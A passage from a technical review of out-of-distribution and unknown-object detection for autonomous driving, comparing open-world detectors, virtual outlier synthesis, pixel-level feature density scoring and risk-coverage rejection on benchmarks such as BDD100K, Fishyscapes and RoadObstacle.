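The defence fairly describes the monitor's purpose, since catching a bike rack labelled "pedestrian" can prevent needless braking. But the 25% gain starts from a very low base. In the table above, VOS raises the share of MS-COCO objects with a matching box from 5.1% to 6.6%. This relative gain of 29% is close to Du's figure, and it leaves more than 90% of the objects without a matching box.

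### Detectors that search for any object

Open-world detectors have an explicit "unknown" output. They box known objects under their class names and other objects as "unknown", and they learn new classes later, when annotators supply labels. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Open World Object Detection*, survey the methods. (This is a different group from the Li, Zhang and colleagues of FOOD-ID.)

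ORE, the first of these detectors, selects background proposals with high objectness scores during training and treats them as examples of unknown objects. But the proposal network learned objectness from known classes, so it tends to select regions that resemble those classes. RandBox avoids this bias by generating proposals at random and using the best-scoring ones as unknown examples.

The Object Localization Network (OLN) learns class-agnostic objectness by replacing the proposal network's object-or-background classifier with two estimates of how well a region fits an object. The first is centerness, which measures how close a location is to the middle of an object, and the second is the region's overlap with the object's true box. OLN learns these estimates only from regions that overlap a labelled object, so an unlabelled armchair never serves as a negative example. The final score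 is the geometric mean of the two estimates. For example, a centerness of 0.81 and an overlap of 0.64 give a score of $\sqrt{0.81 \times 0.64} = 0.72$.

OLN only locates objects, so another component has to decide whether each one is known. OW-RCNN combines a class-agnostic objectness score with a score for each known class. It labels a region unknown if objectness is high and the class scores are low, and background if all the scores are low. It then fits Gaussian mixtures to the classifier's outputs to catch overconfident labels, much as GMM-Det does. The density is needed only for this last step, because the objectness score has already separated objects from background.

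The table shows results from the survey by Li and colleagues with the 20 Pascal VOC classes as known and the other 60 MS-COCO classes as unknown.

| Detector | Source of unknown examples or proposals | Unknown recall | mAP on known classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORE | its own proposal network | 4.9% | 56.0% |
| RandBox | random boxes | 10.6% | 61.8% |
| OW-RCNN | class-agnostic objectness | 37.7% | 63.0% |
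| DOWB | a pretrained language-image model | 39.0% | 56.8% |
| MAVL with ORE | a pretrained language-image model | 50.1% | 64.0% |

Class-agnostic objectness found nearly eight times as many unknown objects as ORE without reducing accuracy on the known classes. Li and colleagues point out that the last two rows are not a fair comparison because the pretrained models bring in extra information. Searching for unknown objects can also interfere with detecting the known classes. To limit this, DOWB uses a separate detection structure and gives uncertain unknown examples a smaller loss weight. On a different split of MS-COCO, DOWB reached an unknown recall of 60.9% and an mAP of 69.4%, compared with 24.0% and 74.2% for CAT, which does not use a language-image model.

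Neither unknown recall nor mAP on the known classes counts false "unknown" boxes. Suppose two detectors each find 40 of 100 unknown objects, one with 50 "unknown" boxes and the other with 4,000. Both have a recall of 40%, but their precision is 80% and 1%. The second detector's 3,960 false boxes could be shadows, drain covers and patches of hedge, and the car might brake for any of them. UnSniffer, another open-world detector, includes a loss that lowers the scores of background regions to reduce false boxes. UnSniffer is also evaluated with the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which would be 53% for the first detector and 2% for the second.

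## Does training a detector on outliers sampled from its own Gaussians help?

Training on sampled outliers helps a detector recognize unfamiliar objects in the boxes it already draws, but the AUROC gain over a plain Mahalanobis score is small. In a test on real road obstacles, it did not help the detector find them.

A driving detector usually trains only on known objects, so it gets no examples of what it should reject. *VOS* (virtual outlier synthesis; Du, Wang and colleagues, 2022) supplies artificial examples, called virtual outliers, by sampling feature vectors where the known classes have low density. It samples features because a vector of 1,024 numbers is far easier to generate than a realistic image.

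### How VOS trains a detector

Faster R-CNN trains in the usual way for the first two thirds of the schedule, which on BDD100K means 60,000 of 90,000 steps. After that, each step also does the following:

1. It adds the box-head vectors of the current objects to a queue for their class and drops the same number of old ones. Each queue holds 300 vectors on BDD100K, where some classes have few boxes, and 1,000 on Pascal VOC.
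2. It recomputes the mean of each class and one tied covariance from the queues.
3. It draws 10,000 vectors from each class's Gaussian and keeps only the least likely one as a virtual outlier.
4. It computes the class scores of the real objects and the virtual outliers, and an extra loss trains the network to tell the two groups apart.

The extra loss uses the energy score, which combines the raw class scores $f_k$ of a vector $z$ into one number:

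$$E(z) = -\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, e^{f_k(z)}.$$

The network learns the weights $w_k$. With all weights equal to 1, raw scores of 5, 1 and 0 give an energy of −5.0. Subtracting 6 from each score leaves the softmax probability of "car" at 97.6% but raises the energy to +1.0, because the energy depends on the overall level of the scores, which the softmax ignores.

Du and colleagues justify the energy as a stand-in for the negative log density of the input. That reading needs care, because ordinary training leaves this level free. In VOS, the extra loss gives the level a meaning. A small network $\phi$ with one hidden layer of 512 units converts the energy into a probability that the object is known, $q(z) = 1/(1+e^{\phi(E(z))})$, and the loss is

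$$L_{\text{unc}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\big[-\log(1-q(v))\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{known}}\big[-\log q(z)\big].$$

The detector's total loss is its ordinary loss plus $0.1\,L_{\text{unc}}$. At test time, VOS gives each box the score $q$ and labels the box unknown if $q$ is below the threshold. VOS uses the Gaussians only during training, so the car's software doesn't compute Mahalanobis distances.

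### Results on BDD100K

Du and colleagues compared VOS with scores that need no retraining and with two other training methods, CSI and Generalized ODIN. CSI adds a self-supervised task in which the network compares rotated versions of objects, and Generalized ODIN replaces the classification layer. Known objects count as positives for FPR95.

| Method | AUROC, MS-COCO / OpenImages | FPR95, MS-COCO / OpenImages | mAP on known classes |
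|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 75.9% / 77.4% | 80.9% / 79.0% | 31.2% |
| Energy, ordinary training | 77.5% / 79.6% | 60.1% / 55.0% | 31.2% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 84.9% / 86.9% | 57.7% / 60.2% | 31.2% |
| Generalized ODIN | 85.2% / 87.2% | 57.3% / 50.2% | 31.8% |
| CSI | 84.1% / 88.0% | 47.1% / 37.1% | 30.6% |
| VOS | 86.9% / 88.5% | 44.3% / 35.5% | 31.3% |

VOS raises the energy score's AUROC by about nine points without changing ordinary detection accuracy. It beats the Mahalanobis distance by only 2.0 points on MS-COCO, and the standard deviation of its own results over three training runs was 2.1 points. The FPR95 gains are larger, at 13 and 25 points, so VOS mostly helps at the strict threshold that a car would use. With a stronger backbone, RegNetX, it reached AUROCs of 89.1% and 92.1%.

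The Mahalanobis baseline used the detector's late features. It omitted the input perturbation that Kimin Lee and colleagues had added for classifiers, because the step that crops features for each box blocked the gradient. PLUM reached higher AUROCs on the same pairings with an ordinary detector, so using backbone features and comparing by box size helped more than retraining did, at least on this benchmark. On Pascal VOC, with MS-COCO as the unknown, VOS had an AUROC of 88.7%, compared with 59.3% for the same Mahalanobis baseline.

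### What the ablations found

Du and colleagues tuned the settings on Pascal VOC images corrupted with speckle noise, which stood in for unknown objects. This avoided tuning on the test data, but noisy photographs of known objects are a poor proxy for unknown ones, such as a sofa on the road. AUROC was 77.0% with 50 vectors per queue and 83.4% with 1,000, though it dipped to 77.7% at 400. Starting the extra loss after 2,000 steps instead of 12,000 lowered AUROC from 83.4% to 78.6%, probably because the classes had not yet separated enough for a Gaussian to describe them. Raising the loss weight to 0.5 reduced the detector's mAP from about 49% to 36.4%.

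They also replaced the virtual outliers with other examples, again on Pascal VOC but with MS-COCO as the unknown.

| Source of the artificial unknowns | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Known features plus Gaussian noise | 68.0% |
| Proposals that the detector confidently calls background | 77.3% |
| Images from a generative network | 83.7% |
| Pure Gaussian noise | 86.0% |
| VOS | 88.7% |
| Real images from OpenImages | 90.2% |

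Training on pure Gaussian noise, which ignores where the known classes lie, came within 2.7 points of VOS. Training on real outlier images beat VOS by only 1.5 points, which Du and colleagues present as a strength of VOS because it needs no outside data.

FPR95 on BDD100K, with MS-COCO as the unknown, rose from 44.3% to 53.0% when the detector learned the virtual outliers as one extra class, and to 49.3% when all the weights $w_k$ in the loss were fixed at 1. The learned weights follow the number of training objects in each class, so at equal raw scores a bicycle gets a higher energy than a car. As with class priors in a Gaussian mixture, this makes rare road users look more novel, although Du and colleagues do not report false alarms by class.

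### When an outlier for one class is typical of another

VOS checks each sampled outlier only against the class whose Gaussian it was drawn from. In *Normalizing Flow based Feature Synthesis for Outlier-Aware Object Detection* (2023), Kumar, Šegvić and colleagues object that a point with low density under one class may have high density under another.

In the two-dimensional example with cars centred on (0, 0) and pedestrians on (8, 0), the least likely of 10,000 car draws has a squared Mahalanobis distance of about 18 from the car mean. The point (8.5, 0) is such a draw, but its squared distance from the pedestrian mean is only 0.06. VOS would then train the detector to reject a point that is typical of pedestrians.

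This happens far less often in many dimensions. In the two-dimensional example, about a third of the least likely car draws fall closer to the pedestrian mean than to the car mean. With 1,024 dimensions and the same separation between the two classes, the share is about 3%, because a draw gets closer to the other class only if it deviates in one particular direction. The objection therefore matters mainly for classes that overlap, such as riders and pedestrians, and for detectors with many classes.

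Flow feature synthesis (FFS), by Kumar and colleagues, fits one normalizing flow to the box features of all known classes together. Because the flow is invertible, FFS can draw a point from the standard Gaussian, run the flow backwards to get a feature vector, and compute that vector's density. It keeps as outliers the draws with the lowest density under the joint distribution of all the classes. The flow trains alongside the detector, and the energy loss is almost the same as in VOS.

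The sampler needs only a few hundred draws per step. Drawing more improved detection up to a point, after which the least likely draw was probably too far out to help the network learn the boundary. With 200 draws, keeping several outliers instead of one made detection worse because some fell among the known objects. Kumar and colleagues also tried moving samples toward lower density until they reached the level of the least likely known object. That placed the outliers exactly at the boundary, but the best FPR95 was 47.2%, worse than the 44.2% from keeping the least likely draw.

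VOS+, built to isolate the objection, rejects any virtual outlier that is more likely under another class than under its own. The table uses Pascal VOC as the known data and a RegNetX backbone.

| Method | AUROC, MS-COCO / OpenImages | FPR95, MS-COCO / OpenImages | mAP on known classes | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOS | 89.0% / 86.0% | 48.2% / 52.7% | 51.5% | 2.4 hours |
| VOS+ | 89.4% / 87.2% | 45.6% / 48.0% | 51.7% | 7.4 hours |
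| FFS | 89.7% / 88.3% | 44.2% / 45.1% | 51.8% | 2.2 hours |

The rejection step helped, so the objection is valid, but the AUROC gains are small. The gap on OpenImages also depends on which VOS run is used for comparison. Du and colleagues reported 87.6% for the same setting, which would cut FFS's advantage from 2.3 points to 0.7.

On driving data, most boxes are cars, so a flow fitted to the boxes of all classes gives low density to regions where only bicycles or trailers occur. The least likely samples, which serve as outliers, may come from those regions. VOS avoids this by keeping an equally long queue for each class. Kumar and colleagues did not compare the two methods on BDD100K.

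The BDD100K test instead took unknown objects from nuImages, so both the known and the unknown objects came from driving footage. FFS reached an AUROC of 77.5%, compared with 76.6% for STUD, which selects dissimilar background patches from neighbouring video frames, and 69.4% for the energy score without outliers. FFS's FPR95 was 76.7%, so about three quarters of the unknown objects still passed as known. AUROCs are much higher when the unknown objects come from MS-COCO, whose images also differ in style.

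### Sampling without Gaussians or class labels

*Non-Parametric Outlier Synthesis* (Tao, Du and colleagues, 2023) drops the parametric density. It scales the training features to unit length and finds those whose $k$-th nearest neighbour is farthest away, which lie at the edge of the known data. Around each one, it draws several candidates from a small spherical Gaussian and keeps the candidate farthest from the training features.

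The tests covered only image classifiers. With 100 ImageNet classes as the known data and a fine-tuned CLIP, a model that learns from images paired with text, the method's average FPR95 was 5.8%, against 19.2% for VOS. Much of that lead depended on a second change, a classification loss that pulls each image's features towards its class. Without this loss, the new sampler's FPR95 was 17.9%, close to that of VOS. Adding the loss to VOS lowered its FPR95 to 15.1%. On all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the two samplers tied at an AUROC of 91.2% when both used the loss, although the new one had a lower FPR95, at 37.9% against 41.3%.

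*Towards Open-World Object-based Anomaly Detection via Self-Supervised Outlier Synthesis* (Isaac-Medina, Gaus and colleagues, 2024) combines virtual outliers with OLN, a detector that searches for any object. OLN uses no class labels, so it has no class Gaussians. Before each pass through the training data, the method clusters the objects' backbone features and treats each cluster as a pseudo-class. It then fits Gaussians to the pseudo-classes and trains on virtual outliers as VOS does.

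The results are average recall, the share of unknown objects found, averaged over several overlap thresholds with up to 100 boxes per image. With BDD100K as known and MS-COCO as unknown, a version that samples from a flow reached 15.9%, while the best of three other methods, which included VOS and FFS, reached 10.5%. With Pascal VOC as known, VOS was ahead, 20.6% to 17.8%. In thermal surveillance footage with vehicles as the unknown class, VOS found none of them and the pseudo-class method reached 18.2%. The network that looks for any object probably accounts for most of these gains, because the virtual outliers serve the same purpose as in VOS.

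Newer methods continue to change how outliers are sampled. *ALOOD* (2026) lists earlier work that generates them with a diffusion model on features, with principal component analysis and, in the lidar method LS-VOS, with an autoencoder. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) treats VOS as a form of outlier exposure in which sampled vectors replace the auxiliary images. This comparison assumes the sampled vectors resemble those that real unknown objects would produce.

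### Do virtual outliers resemble real road objects?

There are good reasons to doubt that training on these virtual outliers helps. In 1,024 dimensions, an ordinary draw from a Gaussian has a squared Mahalanobis distance of about 1,024 from the class mean. The least likely of 10,000 draws, which serves as the virtual outlier, has one of about 1,200, so it is only about 8% farther from the mean, in a random direction. The energy depends only on the raw class scores. Each score is a weighted sum of the coordinates, so the scores of virtual outliers spread only about 8% wider than those of ordinary draws.

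Sampling error can place the virtual outliers inside the known data. On BDD100K the queues hold 3,000 vectors in total. If the features were exactly Gaussian, a covariance estimated from so few vectors would give a new object from a known class an average squared distance of about 1,570, more than the virtual outlier's 1,200.

VOS still improves detection, so the network must be learning something useful from these vectors. It may be learning to distinguish its own features from Gaussian imitations of them, which would fit the good result for pure noise. Isaac-Medina and colleagues also found that the number of draws mattered little. Their method did best with 300 and fairly well with 50 to 10,000.

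Real unknown objects often have different features from these sampled outliers. Müller and Hein found that unknown images tend to produce short feature vectors, and in Lee, Park and Kang's tests, a zebra's feature vector was close to a horse's. A sample from the tail of a Gaussian is neither short nor close to a class mean. A direct check would compute the box features of real road obstacles and measure how close they are to the virtual outliers. Du and colleagues plot virtual outliers alongside known objects only, and Kumar and colleagues also plot background patches.

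*Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues, 2026) provides an indirect test on roads. The study trained VOS on nuImages and counted how many real obstacles it found in three road-anomaly datasets. It compared VOS with an ordinary detector, with every box that detector drew counted as "unknown", and with the paper's own method, SynOE-OD, which trains on artificial objects painted into the images.

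| Training | RoadObstacle, found / false boxes | RoadAnomaly, found / false boxes | Lost and Found, found / false boxes | mAP on known classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known objects only | 25.5% / 144 | 60.9% / 6,772 | 28.7% / 3,932 | 42.2% |
| VOS | 2.9% / 17 | 39.8% / 2,359 | 17.3% / 921 | 42.0% |
| SynOE-OD | 85.2% / 471 | 57.3% / 1,222 | 64.6% / 2,565 | 40.6% |

VOS found 16 of the 557 objects in RoadObstacle. The comparison favors the ordinary detector, because a box it draws on an obstacle counts as a success even if the label is "car". But more of its boxes are false. On Lost and Found, 12% of them were correct, compared with 27% for VOS. Even so, VOS is of little use as an obstacle alarm, because it missed 97% of the obstacles in RoadObstacle.

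Ilyas and colleagues attribute the failure to where VOS applies its outliers. The sampled vectors enter the classification head, so they affect how the detector labels a box but don't give the proposal network examples of objects to search for. If they are right, even realistic virtual outliers would leave most obstacles without a box. The counts alone aren't enough to confirm this explanation, because they don't separate obstacles that got no box from those that VOS boxed and accepted as known.

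SynOE-OD adds outliers to the images instead of sampling them from Gaussians. An image generator paints objects from a list of 90 unusual items into street scenes, and a detector that finds objects from text prompts checks the result and corrects the box. The detector being trained then learns "unknown" as an extra class. Adding this class hurt VOS, but here each outlier has pixels and a box, so it trains the whole detector to locate such objects.

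Part of SynOE-OD's advantage may come from pretraining on MS-COCO, which contains many animals and household objects. But when Ilyas and colleagues varied only the amount of painted data in a separate experiment, using a quarter of the painted images raised the same pretrained detector's average precision on RoadObstacle from 12.0% to 46.4%. Its mAP on the known classes fell only from 40.4% to 40.0%. With all the painted images, the known classes lost about two points on average. Bicycles and trailers lost the most; they were already rare, and the generator sometimes painted over them.

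## How is feature density computed for every pixel of a road scene?

An engineer can score objects that get no box by fitting a density to a segmenter's feature vectors from the training images, scoring every feature vector of a new image, and interpolating the scores to get one per pixel. In all but one of the studies below, the unknowns are objects outside the 19 Cityscapes classes. Henriksson, Berger and colleagues instead keep the classes the same and change the city, the camera and sometimes the labelling rules.

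### From a feature map to a score map

A Cityscapes image is 2,048 × 1,024 pixels. DeepLabv3+, a widely used convolutional segmenter, can compute its deep features at a stride of 16, which produces one vector for each patch of 16 × 16 pixels, or 8,192 vectors in a 128 × 64 grid.

A coarse grid can hide small objects. Suppose each cell's vector were the average over its 256 pixels, and an obstacle's vector had a squared Mahalanobis distance of 100 from the road mean. An obstacle of 10 × 10 pixels inside one cell fills 39% of it, which reduces the squared distance to about 15. If the obstacle straddles four cells evenly, the squared distance in each is about 1, and it looks like road. Real networks mix pixels in a more complicated way, but the loss of detail is similar.

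At the edges of known objects, mixing causes false alarms instead. In the earlier example of a box that was too wide, car vectors averaged (0, 0) and road vectors (0, 7), so a cell that is half car and half road might have the vector (0, 3.5). If road vectors vary as much as car vectors, its squared distance from both means is 49, which almost no ordinary car or road vector would reach. Interpolating vectors between neighbouring cells creates more such mixtures. Interpolating scores avoids this, because the average of two low scores is low, but it doesn't fix cells that already cover both classes.

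An engineer must also decide whether to score each vector alone or model the whole map. Neighbouring vectors are strongly correlated, and Galesso, Schröppel and colleagues (2024) argue in *Diffusion for Out-of-Distribution Detection on Road Scenes and Beyond* that this correlation can hide anomalies. Their method adds noise to a feature vector, estimates the noise with a network trained on known vectors, and uses the error in the estimated direction as the anomaly score. If the network also processed the neighbouring vectors, it could use them to estimate the noise well even for an unfamiliar object, which would then score as familiar. They therefore replaced the usual image-diffusion network with a small one that processes each vector alone. Each score still reflects some context, because the segmenter computes each vector from an area much larger than its patch.

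### The Fishyscapes baselines

Blum and colleagues tested two density methods when they introduced Fishyscapes in 2019. Both used a DeepLabv3+ already trained on Cityscapes, so segmentation accuracy didn't change.

One method compared each vector with its 20 nearest neighbours among vectors from 1,000 training images. A variant that also used class labels had an AP of 15.8% on pasted objects, compared with 44.0% for the original. This was partly because a patch can contain several classes, and the variant had to assign the patch's vector to all of them.

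In the other method, Blum and colleagues trained a normalizing flow with 32 coupling layers on about 22 million vectors, without class labels. They could choose the flow's settings by its likelihood on known vectors, and needed anomalies only to choose the layer. They had to take the vectors before the ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. Some features may be negative in every training vector, so the ReLU would make them constant, and a flow can increase the likelihood of a constant without limit.

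The table gives AP and FPR95, with anomalous pixels as the positives. Static is the Fishyscapes set with pasted Pascal VOC objects.

| Score | Lost and Found, AP / FPR95 | Static, AP / FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.3% / 95.0% | 2.5% / 95.0% |
| Softmax confidence | 1.8% / 44.8% | 12.9% / 39.8% |
| Nearest neighbours | 3.5% / 30.0% | 44.0% / 20.2% |
| Flow, one layer | 3.0% / 32.9% | 40.9% / 21.3% |
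| Flow, least anomalous score over several layers | 4.3% / 47.2% | 62.1% / 17.4% |
| Flow, layers weighted using known anomalies | 4.7% / 24.4% | 57.2% / 13.4% |

Blum and colleagues concluded that flows outperform nearest neighbours on all their datasets, but this holds only for the flows that combine layers. The one-layer flow had a lower AP than nearest neighbours on three of the four test sets, so much of the advantage came from combining layers.

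The pasted objects also made the task easier. Between March and June 2019, Blum and colleagues collected new objects from the web and blended them into the images more carefully, adding blur and glow. The AP of the flow with the least anomalous score fell from 78.9% to 41.9%, while that of softmax confidence stayed at about 18%. The drop suggests that the flow had partly detected the pasting itself, although the new objects may also have contributed.

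### A Gaussian mixture in place of the softmax

The Fishyscapes baselines fit a density to features that the segmenter learned for another purpose. *GMMSeg* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) trains the features and the density together. It shortens each pixel's feature vector to 64 numbers and replaces the softmax layer with a mixture of five Gaussians per class, each with a diagonal covariance, for a total of 95 Gaussians across the 19 Cityscapes classes.

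Each training step first updates the Gaussians to maximize the likelihood of recent pixel vectors, which a memory stores in queues of 32,000 per Gaussian. To keep the memory varied, it takes only 100 pixels per class from each image. Within each class, the update spreads the pixels evenly over the five Gaussians so that no single one takes most of them. The step then trains the network with the ordinary classification loss, using class probabilities computed from the Gaussians with Bayes' rule. At test time, a pixel's anomaly score is the negative of its density under the best-fitting class.

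On the Lost and Found validation images of Fishyscapes, GMMSeg with DeepLabv3+ had an AP of 43.5% and an FPR95 of 13.1%. A Mahalanobis score with one Gaussian per class, fitted to an ordinary DeepLabv3+, had an AP of 27.8% and an FPR95 of 30.2%. The two methods differ in both the number of Gaussians and the training, so it is unclear from this comparison which difference mattered more.

In a second experiment, Liang and colleagues trained the same mixture, including its means and covariances, entirely with the classification loss. Segmentation accuracy barely changed, at 81.0% against 81.1%, but the AP fell from 43.5% to 17.7% and the FPR95 rose from 13.1% to 51.8%. The classification loss depends only on the ratios between the class densities, so it doesn't fit the Gaussians to the known vectors, and a softmax doesn't model where those vectors lie either.

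### A flow on energy scores

Retraining a segmenter takes a lot of compute, and a carmaker may not want to change one it has already approved. *Concurrent Misclassification and Out-of-Distribution Detection for Semantic Segmentation via Energy-Based Normalizing Flow* (Gudovskiy, Okuno and Nakata, 2023) leaves the segmenter fixed and adds a small normalizing flow called FlowEneDet. At each pixel, the flow takes two numbers derived from the energy, the summary of raw class scores that VOS also uses. The networks inside its coupling layers use 7 × 7 convolutions, so the scores of neighbouring pixels affect the result.

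FlowEneDet models two groups of Cityscapes pixels: those the segmenter classifies correctly, and those that it misclassifies or that annotators left unassigned ("void"). The score is the probability that a pixel belongs to the second group. This makes the method closer to a classifier than to a density model of known data, and Gudovskiy and colleagues note that its training objective is equivalent to cross-entropy. Void regions can contain unlabelled objects, so FlowEneDet also trains on some examples of what it should flag.

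One version adds 32 numbers pooled from the segmenter's feature vector. With scores averaged over three image sizes, it reached an AP of 50.2% and an FPR95 of 5.2% on the Lost and Found test images. The extra features worsened results on pasted objects, lowering the AP from 67.8% to 61.1% and raising the FPR95 from 21.6% to 32.0%. Gudovskiy and colleagues suspect their simple pooling loses information about those objects. The flow slowed the segmenter from 5.2 to 3.6 frames per second on a workstation graphics card, and averaging over three sizes slowed it to 0.9.

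### Nearest neighbours in transformer features

In *Far Away in the Deep Space*, Galesso, Argus and Brox (2022) returned to nearest neighbours, two years before the diffusion method from the same group. They adapted an approach that had worked for whole images in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022), where the motivation was that deep features may not be Gaussian. If the $k$-th nearest of $N$ training vectors lies at distance $r_k$, a standard density estimate in $D$ dimensions is

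$$\hat p(z) = \frac{k}{N\,V_D\,r_k^D},$$

where $V_D$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1. Ranking vectors by $r_k$ therefore gives the same order as ranking them by this density.

Galesso and colleagues store 100,000 vectors from the segmenter's training images, selected class by class to cover the variety within each class. They score a new vector by its average distance to the three nearest stored vectors. In transformers, they use the "key" vectors, which help the network decide which parts of the image should influence each location. They then scale this distance and the energy to similar ranges and add them to get the final score.

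The choice of backbone mattered more than the choice of score. The table gives AP on RoadAnomaly, a set of 60 web images with animals, unusual vehicles and other unknown objects.

| Backbone | Energy | Nearest neighbours | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 28.6% | 27.8% | 33.6% |
| ConvNeXt-T (convolutional) | 40.0% | 40.9% | 46.7% |
| MiT-B2 (transformer) | 69.6% | 72.6% | 77.9% |
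| ViT-S (transformer) | 56.4% | 79.5% | 79.8% |

Galesso and colleagues attribute part of the transformers' advantage to their attention heads, each of which computes a separate part of the feature vector. Splitting ConvNeXt's features into three independent groups also improved its nearest-neighbour scores. Detection of unknown objects usually peaked earlier in training than segmentation accuracy and then declined, so a segmenter chosen for its accuracy on known classes may be a poor source of features for detecting unknown objects.

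A 1,280 × 720 image has 3,600 cells at a stride of 16, so an exact search through 100,000 stored vectors computes 360 million distances per frame. Accuracy was still improving with a million stored vectors, which would require ten times as many distances.

The next table compares the four methods on the Lost and Found test images of Fishyscapes. These are historical results, and newer methods fit densities to features from large pretrained models.

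| Method | What it fits or stores | Features | AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blum and colleagues, 2019 | a flow for each of several layers | DeepLabv3+ layers | 4.3% | 47.2% |
| Liang and colleagues, 2022 | five Gaussians per class | 64 numbers, trained with the Gaussians | 55.6% | 6.6% |
| Gudovskiy and colleagues, 2023 | a flow for two groups of pixels | energy and 32 pooled features | 50.2% | 5.2% |
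| Galesso and colleagues, 2022 | 100,000 stored vectors | transformer keys | 62.2% | 8.9% |

All four used segmenters trained on Cityscapes, but each used a different network. On RoadAnomaly, the plain energy score's AP doubled when only the segmentation network changed, so the table can't show whether a higher result comes from a better density model or better features.

### Why a good AP can come with a poor FPR95

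The nearest-neighbour method has the best AP in the table, but GMMSeg and FlowEneDet have better FPR95s. The two metrics can rank methods differently because AP depends mostly on the highest-scoring pixels, whereas FPR95 depends on the anomalous pixels that are hardest to find. Galesso and colleagues attribute the nearest-neighbour method's weakness on small obstacles to the transformer's coarse grid.

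Suppose a test set has a million known pixels and 10,000 anomalous ones. A method scores 9,000 of the anomalous pixels above every known pixel, and the other 1,000, which belong to distant obstacles, in the middle of the known ones. The AP is about 90%. To catch 95% of the anomalous pixels, however, the threshold has to drop to the middle of the known pixels' scores, so the FPR95 is 50%. In an extreme case from the results that Galesso and colleagues collected for RoadAnomaly21, a score built on Mask2Former, a segmenter that predicts whole regions, had an AP of 76.3% and an FPR95 of 93.9%.

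Large objects contribute most of the anomalous pixels, so a method can get a good AP while missing small objects. Pixels of known classes with high anomaly scores add to the problem, and they come mainly from three sources.

- Class boundaries produce mixed vectors. A car of 200 × 100 pixels has an outline of 600 pixels, and a band one cell wide along it covers about 9,600. An obstacle of 20 × 20 pixels covers 400. If the whole band scores above the obstacle, a threshold low enough to catch the obstacle flags 24 times as many car and road pixels.
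- Distant objects cover only a few cells, so their vectors contain a lot of the surroundings. Galesso and colleagues found that the energy score wrongly marked boundaries and distant objects more often than their combined score did.
- Rare textures may have few similar vectors in the training data. Gudovskiy and colleagues saw noisy scores on road patterns and on clutter in the background with a convolutional backbone, and cleaner ones with a transformer. Blum and colleagues saw many false alarms in the housing areas, industrial areas and car parks of Lost and Found, which look different from Cityscapes.

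Averaging scores over several image sizes can reduce these errors. In the energy-only version of FlowEneDet, averaging cut the FPR95 on the Lost and Found validation images from 18.7% to 10.1%, but raised the AP only from 39.9% to 41.8%. Gudovskiy and colleagues think the averaging smooths out isolated false alarms.

Even a low FPR95 can mean many false alarms. At 8.9%, the nearest-neighbour method would wrongly flag about 187,000 of the 2.1 million pixels in a typical frame. The software would have to discard most of them, for example by ignoring everything off the road or any region too thin to be an object.

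### Rejecting pixels: risk against coverage

A segmenter can also use a density score to withhold doubtful labels. Henriksson and colleagues tested how many errors a segmenter avoids by giving no label to pixels with a large Mahalanobis distance, and how much of the image it then leaves unlabeled.

They measured risk as 1 − IoU, where IoU for a class is the number of correctly labelled pixels divided by the number that either belong to the class or carry its label. Coverage is the share of labelled pixels that keep a prediction. Suppose 100 pixels are car or are labelled "car". Of these, 80 are both, 10 are road labelled "car", and 10 are car labelled "road", so the risk is 20%. If the monitor rejects two correct pixels, six road pixels labelled "car" and two car pixels labelled "road", the IoU rises to 78/90 and the risk falls to 13.3% at 90% coverage. Repeating this for many thresholds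 gives a curve of risk against coverage.

Henriksson and colleagues fitted Gaussians to the 19 softmax probabilities of correctly classified Cityscapes pixels and measured each pixel's distance to the Gaussian of its predicted class. This distance measures whether a pixel's probabilities are typical of correct predictions. Because it uses softmax probabilities, it can't detect that a pixel fits every class badly, so it is better suited to finding errors than unknown objects.

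They applied the method to three segmenters trained on Cityscapes: DeepLabv3+ with a ResNet-101 backbone, DeepLabv3+ with a smaller MobileNetV2 backbone, and PSPNet. The test images came from Cityscapes, KITTI-360, Audi's A2D2 and BDD100K. Their example safety requirement was a risk of at most 15% at a coverage of at least 50%. The table gives results for DeepLabv3+ with ResNet-101, which did best on every dataset except Cityscapes. The AUROC measures how well the distance separates correct from incorrect pixels.

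| Test images | IoU without rejection | AUROC | Coverage at 15% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, validation | 81.0% | 88% | 98.7% |
| KITTI-360, validation (Karlsruhe) | 74.7% | 79% | 93.5% |
| A2D2 (south-east Germany) | 68.8% | 69% | 42.7% |
| BDD100K, United States | 57.5% | 73% | 0.6% |
| BDD100K, Israel | 57.3% | 69% | 0.1% |

On KITTI-360, rejecting 6.5% of the pixels was enough to meet the requirement. On BDD100K, the segmenter would have had to reject almost every pixel, and even at 50% coverage the risk was 28.6%. On A2D2, it narrowly missed the requirement, with a risk of 15.2% at 50% coverage. The distance was worst at finding errors on the datasets where the segmenter made the most errors.

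Differences between the datasets cause some of the failures. A2D2 divides some classes more finely than Cityscapes, and some BDD100K cameras don't face forwards. When labelling rules differ, pixels can count as errors even if the segmenter has recognized the object.

The coverage figures are also optimistic because Henriksson and colleagues tried 60 thresholds for each image, from the smallest distance in that image to the largest. They point out that a car on the road would need a threshold fixed in advance. A stricter threshold should never raise the risk, but with PSPNet it did on several datasets because the monitor rejected correct pixels before incorrect ones.

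Rejecting a pixel does not make the scene safe. Henriksson and colleagues recommend that the car proceed with caution where the segmenter gives no label, but the pixel scores alone don't determine how many unlabeled pixels, or which ones, should make it slow down.

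## Can a distance-preserving backbone stop unknown inputs from looking familiar?

A distance-preserving backbone helps a little on image classifiers, and most of the benefit seems to come from residual connections, which many driving backbones already have. But when researchers varied the weather and time of day in road scenes, a distance-preserving segmenter's density scores were worse than its softmax output at identifying wrong labels.

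### How a sofa can get a car's feature vector

A classifier is trained only to tell the known classes apart, so it can discard everything else about an object. Suppose width alone separates cars from pedestrians, and a network learns to compute only width. A car seen from behind is about 1.8 metres wide, and so are many sofas. Both get a feature value of 1.8, so any density model, whether a Gaussian, a normalizing flow or a nearest-neighbour search, gives them the same density. This problem is called feature collapse. The zebra that passed as a horse in the tests of Lee, Park and Kang is a milder case.

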